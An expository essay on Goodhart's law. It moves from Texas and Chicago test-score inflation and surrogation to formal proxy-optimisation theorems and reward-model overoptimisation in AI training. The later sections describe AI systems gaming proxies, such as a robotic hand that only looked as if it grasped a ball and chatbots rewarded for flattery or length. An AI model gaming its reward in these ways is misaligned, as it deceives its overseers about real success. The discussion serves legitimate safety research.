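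Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' averages on these tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, but hardly at all with their averages on the state test. This would be a serious failure by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, but the pattern doesn't seem to hold across the state. Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* used data on all eligible pupils and found moderate to high correlations with another test, and Klein and colleagues had warned that their 20 schools might be unusual. Neither point affects the comparison with NAEP, because a test can rank pupils correctly in any one year and still exaggerate how much they have all improved.

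### Changed answers in Chicago

Some teachers raised scores by filling in their pupils' answers after the test. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this kind of cheating in years of answer sheets from Chicago's elementary schools. They reasoned that it would leave two signs. The pupils' scores would jump, then fall back the next year when they had another teacher. The answer sheets would also show unusual patterns, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

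Either trace alone could have an innocent explanation. A very good teacher also produces a jump in scores, and a class that has just practised one topic may give similar answers. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted the classrooms that had both, and estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. This is a lower bound because a careful cheat, who changes a few answers at random, would escape detection. Cheating also became more common in low-scoring classrooms when the city attached greater consequences to the scores.

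In 2002 the school system let them test the method. It retested about 120 classrooms under supervision, including suspect classrooms, classrooms with large gains but normal answers, and some chosen at random. Scores in the suspect classrooms fell by more than a full grade level on average. The classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept most of their gains, which shows that some of the biggest gains in the city were real.

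### When accountability helped

Comparing two tests shows how much of a gain is specific to one of them, but not what would have happened without accountability, since NAEP scores were rising in much of the country anyway. In Texas, fourth-grade NAEP scores rose much more than they did nationally in maths, but not in reading.

Dee and Jacob (2011) compared states that already had school accountability before No Child Left Behind with states where the law introduced it. If the law made a difference, scores should have improved more in the second group. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP by 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no effect on fourth-grade reading. Schools were not rewarded for NAEP results, so coaching probably doesn't explain the maths gain.

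Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. At schools in danger of the lowest rating, pupils scored higher on the state test. They were later more likely to finish a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. But schools within reach of a higher rating produced no overall benefit, and their low-scoring pupils later got less education and earned less. Those schools had placed more of these pupils in special education, which kept their scores out of the rating.

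So some pupils made lasting gains in the same state and decade as the inflated "miracle". A school trying to avoid the lowest rating may have to teach its weakest pupils better, whereas one that needs a slightly higher pass rate can raise it by leaving those pupils out of the count.

Derek Neal thinks the basic mistake is to use one testing system both to measure achievement and to motivate teachers. Measuring progress requires similar questions every year, which teachers can learn to predict. He proposes two separate tests. One would stay the same and carry no consequences for schools. The other would change its content and format so much each year that teachers could best prepare students by teaching the whole subject. Koretz and Anton Beguin suggested hiding unfamiliar questions inside the ordinary test instead, which is cheaper but takes up scarce space on the test.

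### Mistaking the measure for the thing

The teachers who changed answers knew that higher scores did not mean their pupils had learned more, but other people lose sight of the difference between a measure and its goal. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named this *surrogation*, in which a manager forgets the goal a measure was meant to represent and acts as though the measure were the goal. For example, a manager who has to satisfy customers may come to think that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction.

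Surrogation is hard to tell from greed, because a manager whose bonus depends on the survey has good reason to favour it either way. Choi, Hecht and Tayler separated the two in experiments in which people made decisions as managers of a company with a stated strategy. Participants tended to choose what improved the measure, even when that worked against the strategy, and paying them according to one measure strengthened the tendency. Self-interest can't explain why it persisted after the experimenters removed that pay, and even when they changed the pay so that favouring the measure cost participants money.

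Paying people on several measures of the same strategy reduced the extra surrogation that pay had caused. One plausible reason is that when a survey score rises while repeat purchases fall, a manager has to ask what both were supposed to show. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, by contrast, an additional measure helps because it covers a task that previously went unpaid.

The three researchers trace surrogation to *attribute substitution*, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. It happens when something is hard to judge, a stand-in for it comes easily to mind, and the person doesn't notice and reject the swap. A head teacher who wonders whether the children enjoy reading and has a table of reading scores on her desk meets the first two conditions every day.

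People can surrogate even without a pay incentive. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that people began to do so when they merely saw a measure, even after hearing that it would count no more towards their pay than any other. In an experiment by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, managers who helped to select the strategy surrogated less. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not seem to have the same effect.

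Gaming can also turn into surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people paid on a single measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that the measure drives the real goal. He suggests they were reconciling their beliefs with their actions. When he let them explain their decisions in writing, they did less of both. A teacher who reluctantly starts drilling test questions for the sake of her job may likewise find it more comfortable, after a few years, to believe that drilling is good teaching.

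These experiments were short, and the participants had no history with the strategies they were following. A teacher who has listened to children read for twenty years has other evidence of how well they read, though she has also seen many more score reports than anyone in a laboratory. Some companies encourage surrogation. In a field study of 27 managers, senior executives designed their dashboards so that their subordinates would treat the measures as the strategy. This can be sensible when the executives have chosen the measures well and keep checking them, because a call-centre worker can't weigh the company's whole strategy during every call.

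Surrogation, or mistaking the measure for the goal, does damage when senior executives do it. Harris and Tayler (2019) give the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by the number of products each customer held. Under pressure to sell, staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The executives who kept celebrating the figure may have surrogated. The employees who opened the accounts were gaming the measure, since they must have known that signing customers up in secret did not build relationships.

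### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a measure can change what people value, not only what they believe. *Value capture* happens when people with rich, subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and they start making decisions by the simplified version instead. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps. A student chooses history because she is curious about the past, and three years later she picks courses to raise her average.

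Nguyen objects both that the number leaves things out and that outsiders choose it. An institution needs measures that mean the same thing in every office or school, so it drops whatever depends on local knowledge. Those measures may serve the institution well, but a person who adopts them as her own values lets people who have never heard of her decide what matters in her life.

Neth agrees that simplified measures distort our values but doubts that this settles whether the measures are bad overall, because people can use them to make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure. Simple goals can also motivate people. The person with the step counter may have meant to get healthier for ten years and only started walking more once she had a number to reach. People can also use their subtler values as an excuse for poor results. A school may sincerely care about every child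 and still fail to notice that its poorest pupils can't read, which is why No Child Left Behind made schools report results separately for each group of pupils.

A shared number also lets people work together without agreeing on everything. Manheim lists several things people want from education, including fitness for work, intellectual curiosity, informed citizens and a satisfying life, and notes that these aims often conflict. Parents who disagree about how to rank them can still agree that children should read better. The danger is that after a few years of tracking reading scores, people forget they disagreed about the aims.

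Nguyen accepts that simple goals can be good for us, and games are his main example. A chess player wants only checkmate for an hour, then puts the board away and asks whether she enjoyed the evening. The pursuit of grades or step counts rarely ends with that kind of reflection. Whether the benefits of a simplified value outweigh its harms therefore depends a good deal on whether a person still asks what it does for her, and would give it up if it did little.

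Suppose a district abolishes its bonus for reading scores. A teacher who drilled her class only for the money will stop. One who believes the scores are the same thing as reading will keep drilling, but she might change her mind if she met a pupil with top marks who couldn't follow a novel. A teacher who has come to value the scores themselves could meet the same pupil, understand what was missing, and still feel that it had been a good year.

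Gaming is the easiest of these problems to discover, at least in principle, because the person who games a measure still knows what it leaves out. An inspector who can promise her that she won't be punished may be able to learn it from her. If everyone in the school has mistaken the score for the goal, nobody there can tell the inspector what has gone wrong, and he will need an audit test to find out.

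## When optimising a proxy harms what it stands for

In the model of the teacher's bonus, a large enough reward for tested skills led her to spend no time on untested ones. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that much the same happens whenever someone fully maximises a proxy that leaves out part of what matters, as long as the included and omitted parts compete for the same limited resources. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to a school or a finance ministry.

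### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

The model describes each state of the world, s, by L features, s₁ to s_L. The construct is true utility, U(s), which measures how good state s is and rises with every feature because people want more of each. Feature i cannot fall below its floor, bᵢ. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and C also rises with every feature because having more of anything uses resources. The proxy counts only some of the L features and rises with each one it counts. An optimiser changes the world step by step, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

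Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

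Suppose every floor is 0 and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so true utility is 16. At first the optimiser can use up spare attention, and true utility rises to a peak of 20, with all four features at 5. But the proxy is then only 10, so the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. This maximises the proxy but lowers true utility to 14.1, less than at the start.

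Diversity ends at its floor because the optimiser can raise the proxy as long as there is diversity left to cut. The proxy omits diversity, so lowering diversity slightly frees some attention without changing the proxy. The optimiser can then use that attention to increase revenue, which raises the proxy. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, however the optimiser works and whatever its motives are. It requires only that the proxy rises with the features it includes, whether or not people care about those features. As Neth points out, it therefore also covers correlated proxies.

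The proof assumes that more of one thing always leaves less for the others. A reader commenting on Thomas and Kwa's *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023) objected that this rules out changes that improve everything at once, which are common in real life. Suppose a worker has 16 waking hours and takes r of them off. Because tired people work badly, she produces r units an hour in the remaining 16 − r hours, for a total of r × (16 − r). An employer who maximises output will give her 8 hours off, not 0. She might prefer 10, so the proxy still misleads the employer, but it protects her free time up to the point where more rest would lower output. A school timetable fits the assumption better, since an hour of reading drills leaves one hour less for music, except where the drills also make other lessons easier to teach.

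### Happiness and beauty

Reaching the floor is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves that the result "may not even be suboptimal", because the omitted features might matter very little. Neth shows how the outcome can also depend on the starting point, using a world with only two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is

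2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state therefore splits them equally, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. This gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64.

Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the optimiser maximises x alone. It ends with y = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true utility are both about 4.25. The table shows its path from two starting points, assuming it cuts beauty only after using up the spare resources.

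| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | utility 6 | utility 4 |
| Spare resources used up | (3.58, 3), utility 6.58 | (4, 2), utility 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (4.25, 0), utility 4.25 | (4.25, 0), utility 4.25 |

Starting from (3, 3), the optimiser makes the world worse. Starting from (2, 2), it makes the world slightly better, but stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better, because gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness loses two units of beauty.

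### When the outcome is sure to be worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under a condition called *compactness*, maximising the proxy pushes true utility below any given level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. Compactness requires that, for any level of utility u, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either worse than u or impossible under the resource constraint. The condition ignores the floors. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would lower it to that level to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would be about −96.

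The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem proves harm only if the floors are low, and they may not be. The example satisfies compactness, yet an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) leaves the world better off, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

Compactness also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)). The ranking of states stays the same, and an optimiser that starts from (3, 3) makes things worse exactly as before. But compactness now fails, because no state can have a utility below 0. Compactness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.

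Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state, because it takes all omitted features to their floors. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse state than today's. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but not at (2, 2), where it is 4, because the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25.

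Once we know that omitted features end at their floors, the conclusion follows almost directly from Actual Balance. This assumption is useful because people can check whether it holds without a formula for welfare. To judge a plan to maximise GDP regardless of everything else, a citizen could ask whether every possible version of her country with no free time would be worse than the country today. She doesn't have to say how much worse. Neth thinks that Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. It is less plausible where things are very bad, since a country in a famine might benefit from maximising only food production.

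### How much is lost, and how soon

Neth measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is the most utility it would be worth giving up to find out the true utility function and maximise that instead. The *actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3), and −0.25, a gain, if the starting state is (2, 2).

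Both measures describe where the optimiser ends up, and the theorem does not show how long it takes to get there. No government has pursued GDP until its citizens had no free time, because ministers have other goals, voters resist, and nobody controls an economy completely. For a finance ministry, the rise and fall along the way matters more than the final state, but predicting when the fall begins requires further assumptions about how the optimiser moves. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who respond strategically, as the landowners did when they moved the company's wind gauge.

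### Remedies

One proposal is that a government might not need a proxy if it chooses consistently. Consistency requires, for instance, that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences are consistent enough acts as though she were maximising some utility function, even if she could never write it down. Neth replies that consistency doesn't limit what one pursues. For example, a government that always prefers more tanks to anything else is consistent.

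Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the optimiser to change anything the proxy omits. If beauty has to stay at 3, the optimiser raises happiness from 3 to 3.58 and stops at a utility of 6.58, very close to the best possible. Every gain in the proxy then raises utility too. But somebody has to know which features to protect and notice when they change, and the designers may have left those features out because they could not measure them.

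They also suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much true utility rises when a little more of the resource goes to feature i. Suppose the website has reached revenue 7, engagement 7, diversity 1 and well-being 1. The squares add up to 100, and true utility is 16. A little more attention would now add seven times as much utility if it went to well-being as it would if it went to revenue. The designers therefore tell the optimiser to maximise revenue plus well-being while holding the other two fixed. The squares of these two features can add up to 50, so both move to 5, and true utility rises to 18. The designers then do the same with engagement and diversity, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps always leads to the best state, provided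 that compactness holds and the functions are smooth and suitably curved.

Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every feature and its sensitivity, and it is unclear why they would need a proxy if they could do that. The objection is weaker when a feature is expensive but possible to measure. A statistics office that cannot survey loneliness every quarter might manage it every five years, which could be often enough to correct the proxy. Using several proxies also helps, though all of them may miss the same feature.

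Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. The Chinese cities that borrowed to meet their growth targets got their new roads first and had to repay the loans later. Welfare can also fall because of a drought or a foreign recession while the policy is doing good. An organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep maximising a proxy after everyone can see that it is failing.

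### The tail of the error

An optimiser often cannot reshape the world and can only choose among existing cases, as the power company did when it picked sites for wind farms. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this kind of selection with the equation

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the construct, and ξ (xi) is the error, which is initially assumed to be independent of G. In regressional failure, someone accepts only cases where M is at least m, then raises m. This failure was mild for the wind farms because the error was normally distributed.

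The result depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, which is *light-tailed*, fewer than 1% of errors above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. Under a *power law*, which is *heavy-tailed*, the chance of an error larger than x falls as a power of x. If it falls as 1/x³, then (4/5)³, or 51%, of errors above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5.

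Suppose half of the possible sites are windy and produce 1 unit of electricity, and the other half are calm and produce nothing. The table shows the share of accepted sites that are windy under three kinds of error, each with a variance between 0.75 and 1. The exponential distribution, in which the chance of an error above x is e^−x, lies on the border between light and heavy tails.

| Minimum score (m) | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (1/x³) |
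|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Being stricter always helps when the error is normally distributed, makes no difference after a certain point when it is exponential, and does harm when it follows a power law. In the power-law case, a company that accepts the best-scoring 56% of sites (m = 2) gets 89% windy ones, while a company that accepts only the best 1.2% (m = 5) gets 66%. This is because a very high score is nearly always due to a huge error, which is about as likely at a calm site as at a windy one.

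El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between measure and construct among the accepted cases. They call the outcome *weak Goodhart* when the correlation is close to zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong Goodhart* when it is negative. The table's power law produces a negative correlation even though the error is independent of the construct. Under that law, errors above some level x average 1.5x. When the minimum score is 10, a calm site needs an error of at least 10, so the accepted calm sites have an average score of 15. A windy site needs an error of only 9, so the accepted windy sites average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5, which is lower than the calm sites' average.

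How strict is too strict depends on the correlation ρ between measure and construct before anyone selects. For power-law errors and a construct with an upper limit, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that harm can begin when someone accepts a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

If a proxy's errors follow a power law, the smallest top group it can safely be used to select is about half of all cases at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. GDP per head has a correlation of 0.98 with Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, so with power-law errors it would be safe only for picking out the top fifth of countries. With normal errors, selection can be far stricter, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection is stricter than roughly one case in 50 billion.

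Harm here means doing worse than with milder selection. In the table, the share of windy sites never falls below the 50% that random choice would give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the construct and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the construct's average among accepted cases returns to its average among all cases as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential one and the construct has no upper limit, the construct's average among accepted cases rises without limit. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that returning to the average is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that they chose the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", when an AI model loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that a random outcome could be very bad if the system producing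 it is powerful.

The sampling error in a school's average test score is probably light-tailed, because the score averages over the luck of many pupils. GDP growth sometimes has much larger errors. Someone who ranked countries by their 2015 growth to find policies to copy would have found Ireland at or near the top, mainly because multinationals had moved assets there. A single case can't establish that the errors follow a power law, but it shows that one extreme error can determine which country ranks first.

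### When the error depends on the construct

Real proxies often violate the assumption that error is independent of the construct, and dropping that assumption can change the results completely. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the construct has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact wherever the construct is above 1 or below −1, and has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 in between. If the whole range had that noise, stricter selection would raise the construct without limit. Exact measurement at the extremes prevents this. An exactly measured case needs a true value of at least 6 to score at least 6, and only about one case in a billion has one. But a case with a true value of 1 has a 0.6% chance of scoring that high because of noise. The highest scores therefore come almost entirely from ordinary cases, so measuring the best cases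 more accurately has made selection worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. In the first, the construct and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When m is large, the average construct among the accepted cases is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m without dependence, 0.62m when c = 0.3 and 0.78m when c = −0.3. A negative covariance raises it because the error tends to be low when the construct is high, so a high score requires a higher construct value to make up for the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so the measure rises with the construct. They call this case *benign* because the construct keeps rising, even though its correlation with the measure among the accepted cases shrinks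 towards zero.

Their second example combines a light-tailed construct with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the construct is smallest. Imagine that companies with the least real business invent the most sales. The construct G is never negative and averages 1 before selection. If the smallest possible error is 1, the probability that the error exceeds x is

e^−G(x^(b−1) − 1)

where b is now a number that sets how quickly large errors become rare. With b = 3, an error above 10 has a probability of e^−99G, so it is likely only where G is close to zero. Among cases that score above 10, the construct averages about 0.01, and as the threshold rises it approaches its minimum of 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word *strong* for this outcome, which is much worse than a negative correlation. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes it worse still. With b = 4, the probability is e^−999G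 and the average is about 0.001, because an error that large now requires an even smaller construct.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the harm may be unlimited. In their example, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the construct, so it looks harmless in the usual statistics. But the error's tail is heaviest where the construct is worst, so selecting for high proxy values drives the construct down indefinitely.

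El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The designer's test accurately reflects users' original tastes but underestimates how far those tastes will drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with users' satisfaction. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, achieved a satisfaction of only 986, while another version would have achieved 56,539. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test on unchanging data can fail to measure an algorithm's effect on its users.

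The error in official statistics can also depend on the true value. Martinez found that autocracies exaggerate growth more in years when it is low. Whether this would mislead someone looking for the fastest-growing countries depends on the extreme cases. If growth and exaggeration were jointly normal, the highest reported growth would still tend to come from countries that grew fast. But if a few governments with stagnant economies reported enormous growth, the highest figures would come from those countries instead.

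*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI will probably end up in the harmful case by default, since the gap between what developers want and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good result. The theorems do not support so strong a claim, because they prove that some forms of dependence are ruinous and others harmless without estimating how common each is. The paper's narrower claim, that developers cannot work out in advance how much optimisation would be too much, is more convincing.

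### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must convey about her preferences before a very capable AI system can safely maximise the resulting proxy. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a share q of outcomes are safe. Any particular outcome has a probability p of being within the system's reach, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be. For the system to reach a safe outcome with probability v, where v is greater than q, the proxy must contain at least

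(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about her preferences. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that p is one in a billion, and that the designer would settle for an even chance of safety. The expression in square brackets is about 4, so she needs 4 billion bits. Choosing between two options conveys at most one bit, so she would have to make at least 4 billion choices.

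If a proxy contains too little information, a system that optimises it does worse than one that acts at random. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, where it can do little harm, but a very capable robot pursuing a badly specified goal can change the world a great deal, and most of the ways it could do so are unsafe.

The figure of 4 billion bits depends on the assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences violate this assumption, since nobody has to be told separately that each possible blackout is bad. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a version in which outcomes fall into groups that are equally good or bad throughout. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable, so grouping them hardly raises p. But the groups are still unrelated to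 one another, and the theorem does not cover preferences that follow a few general principles.

Weaker optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues let the system maximise λ times the expected proxy minus a penalty for departing from the best behaviour available to someone who knows neither the environment nor the designer's preferences. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. They prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*, which says that some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than that uninformed behaviour, however few bits the designer can convey. This holds provided several ways to act look equally good without information but some would turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find the right value of λ, so a developer would have to look for it by experiment.

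## Proxy objectives in AI training and testing

Chatbot developers want helpful answers, but a training algorithm works by raising a number, and nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Developers therefore train a second AI model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is a proxy for what they need.

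### From human ratings to a reward

To build a reward model, developers have a chatbot write pairs of answers to many prompts and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They then train the reward model to give every answer a score, r, that fits those choices. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. After this step the raters are no longer needed. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*. A simpler method is *best-of-n* sampling, where the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

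Training on human feedback can lose things that matter at each stage. Raters reward what they can see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. The reward model then learns from a limited number of the raters' comparisons, and is least reliable for answers unlike any they saw.

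Even with a perfect reward, the trained system may learn something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. The model can learn to rely on the leaves in the background, and then fail when an insect sits on something else.

### The first measured curves

Finding out how far a reward model can be trusted takes a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the small models and checked the results with the gold model.

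They measured optimisation pressure by how far the chatbot's answers had moved from where they started. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

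Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The table shows best-of-n sampling with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3. The score is in standard deviations, and the chatbot's average answer before optimisation scores 0.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
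| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Someone who saw only the small model's score would keep increasing n, because the best of 60,000 answers always scores at least as high as the best of the first 43.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This qualifies Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. However, Gao and colleagues needed the gold model to estimate α and β, and a developer with real users has no gold model.

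Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so the distance d is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

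Regressional failure cannot explain the fall, because with normal noise the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the small model's. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots produce such overlong answers in other experiments.

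One common precaution is to reduce the reward as the chatbot moves further from its starting point. In their experiments, this worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Collecting fresh ratings during training looks more promising. By their formula, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds would add 1.4 standard deviations. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

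The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot detect a gap between what raters choose and what people need, because it treats the gold model's score as the truth. If the gold model had learned from human ratings to score flattery highly, a chatbot that learned to flatter would have counted as a success.

### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They represent a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy leads to each action in each situation. All the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction until the point hits a side, then along that side for as long as the proxy keeps rising.

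Suppose a cleaning robot has 12 hours to divide between vacuuming, mopping and standing idle. Its owner values an hour of mopping at 2 and an hour of vacuuming at 1, but the designers swapped these weights in the robot's objective.

| Stage | Vacuuming, mopping, idle (hours) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 12 |
| No idle time left | 8, 4, 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 12, 0, 0 | 24 | 12 |

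At first the robot vacuums during its idle time, which raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by giving up mopping, which lowers the true reward.

The slowdown in the proxy's growth gives a warning. Moving the first four hours added 8 points to the proxy, and moving the next four added only 4. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Designers should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change drops below sin θ times its fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. An angle of 0 means that the two rank all policies identically. In the example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87 of the fastest possible rate. The rate falls to 0.5 of that maximum when the idle time runs out, so the rule stops the robot at the best point on its path. If the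 designers had been sure that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 0.34, and they could safely have continued.

The rule guards against a decline under every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops too soon. If the owner had valued vacuuming at 3 and mopping at 1, stopping at (8, 4, 0) would have given a reward of 28 instead of 36. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It also gives no guarantee if the designers underestimate θ.

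Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in commercial training, where developers choose the reward deliberately but also train much larger systems to maximise it.

### More data and a larger judge

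The 2022 curves did not show how much optimisation a given quantity of ratings can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise the largest possible gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 8.7 and the largest possible gain by about 17%, from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

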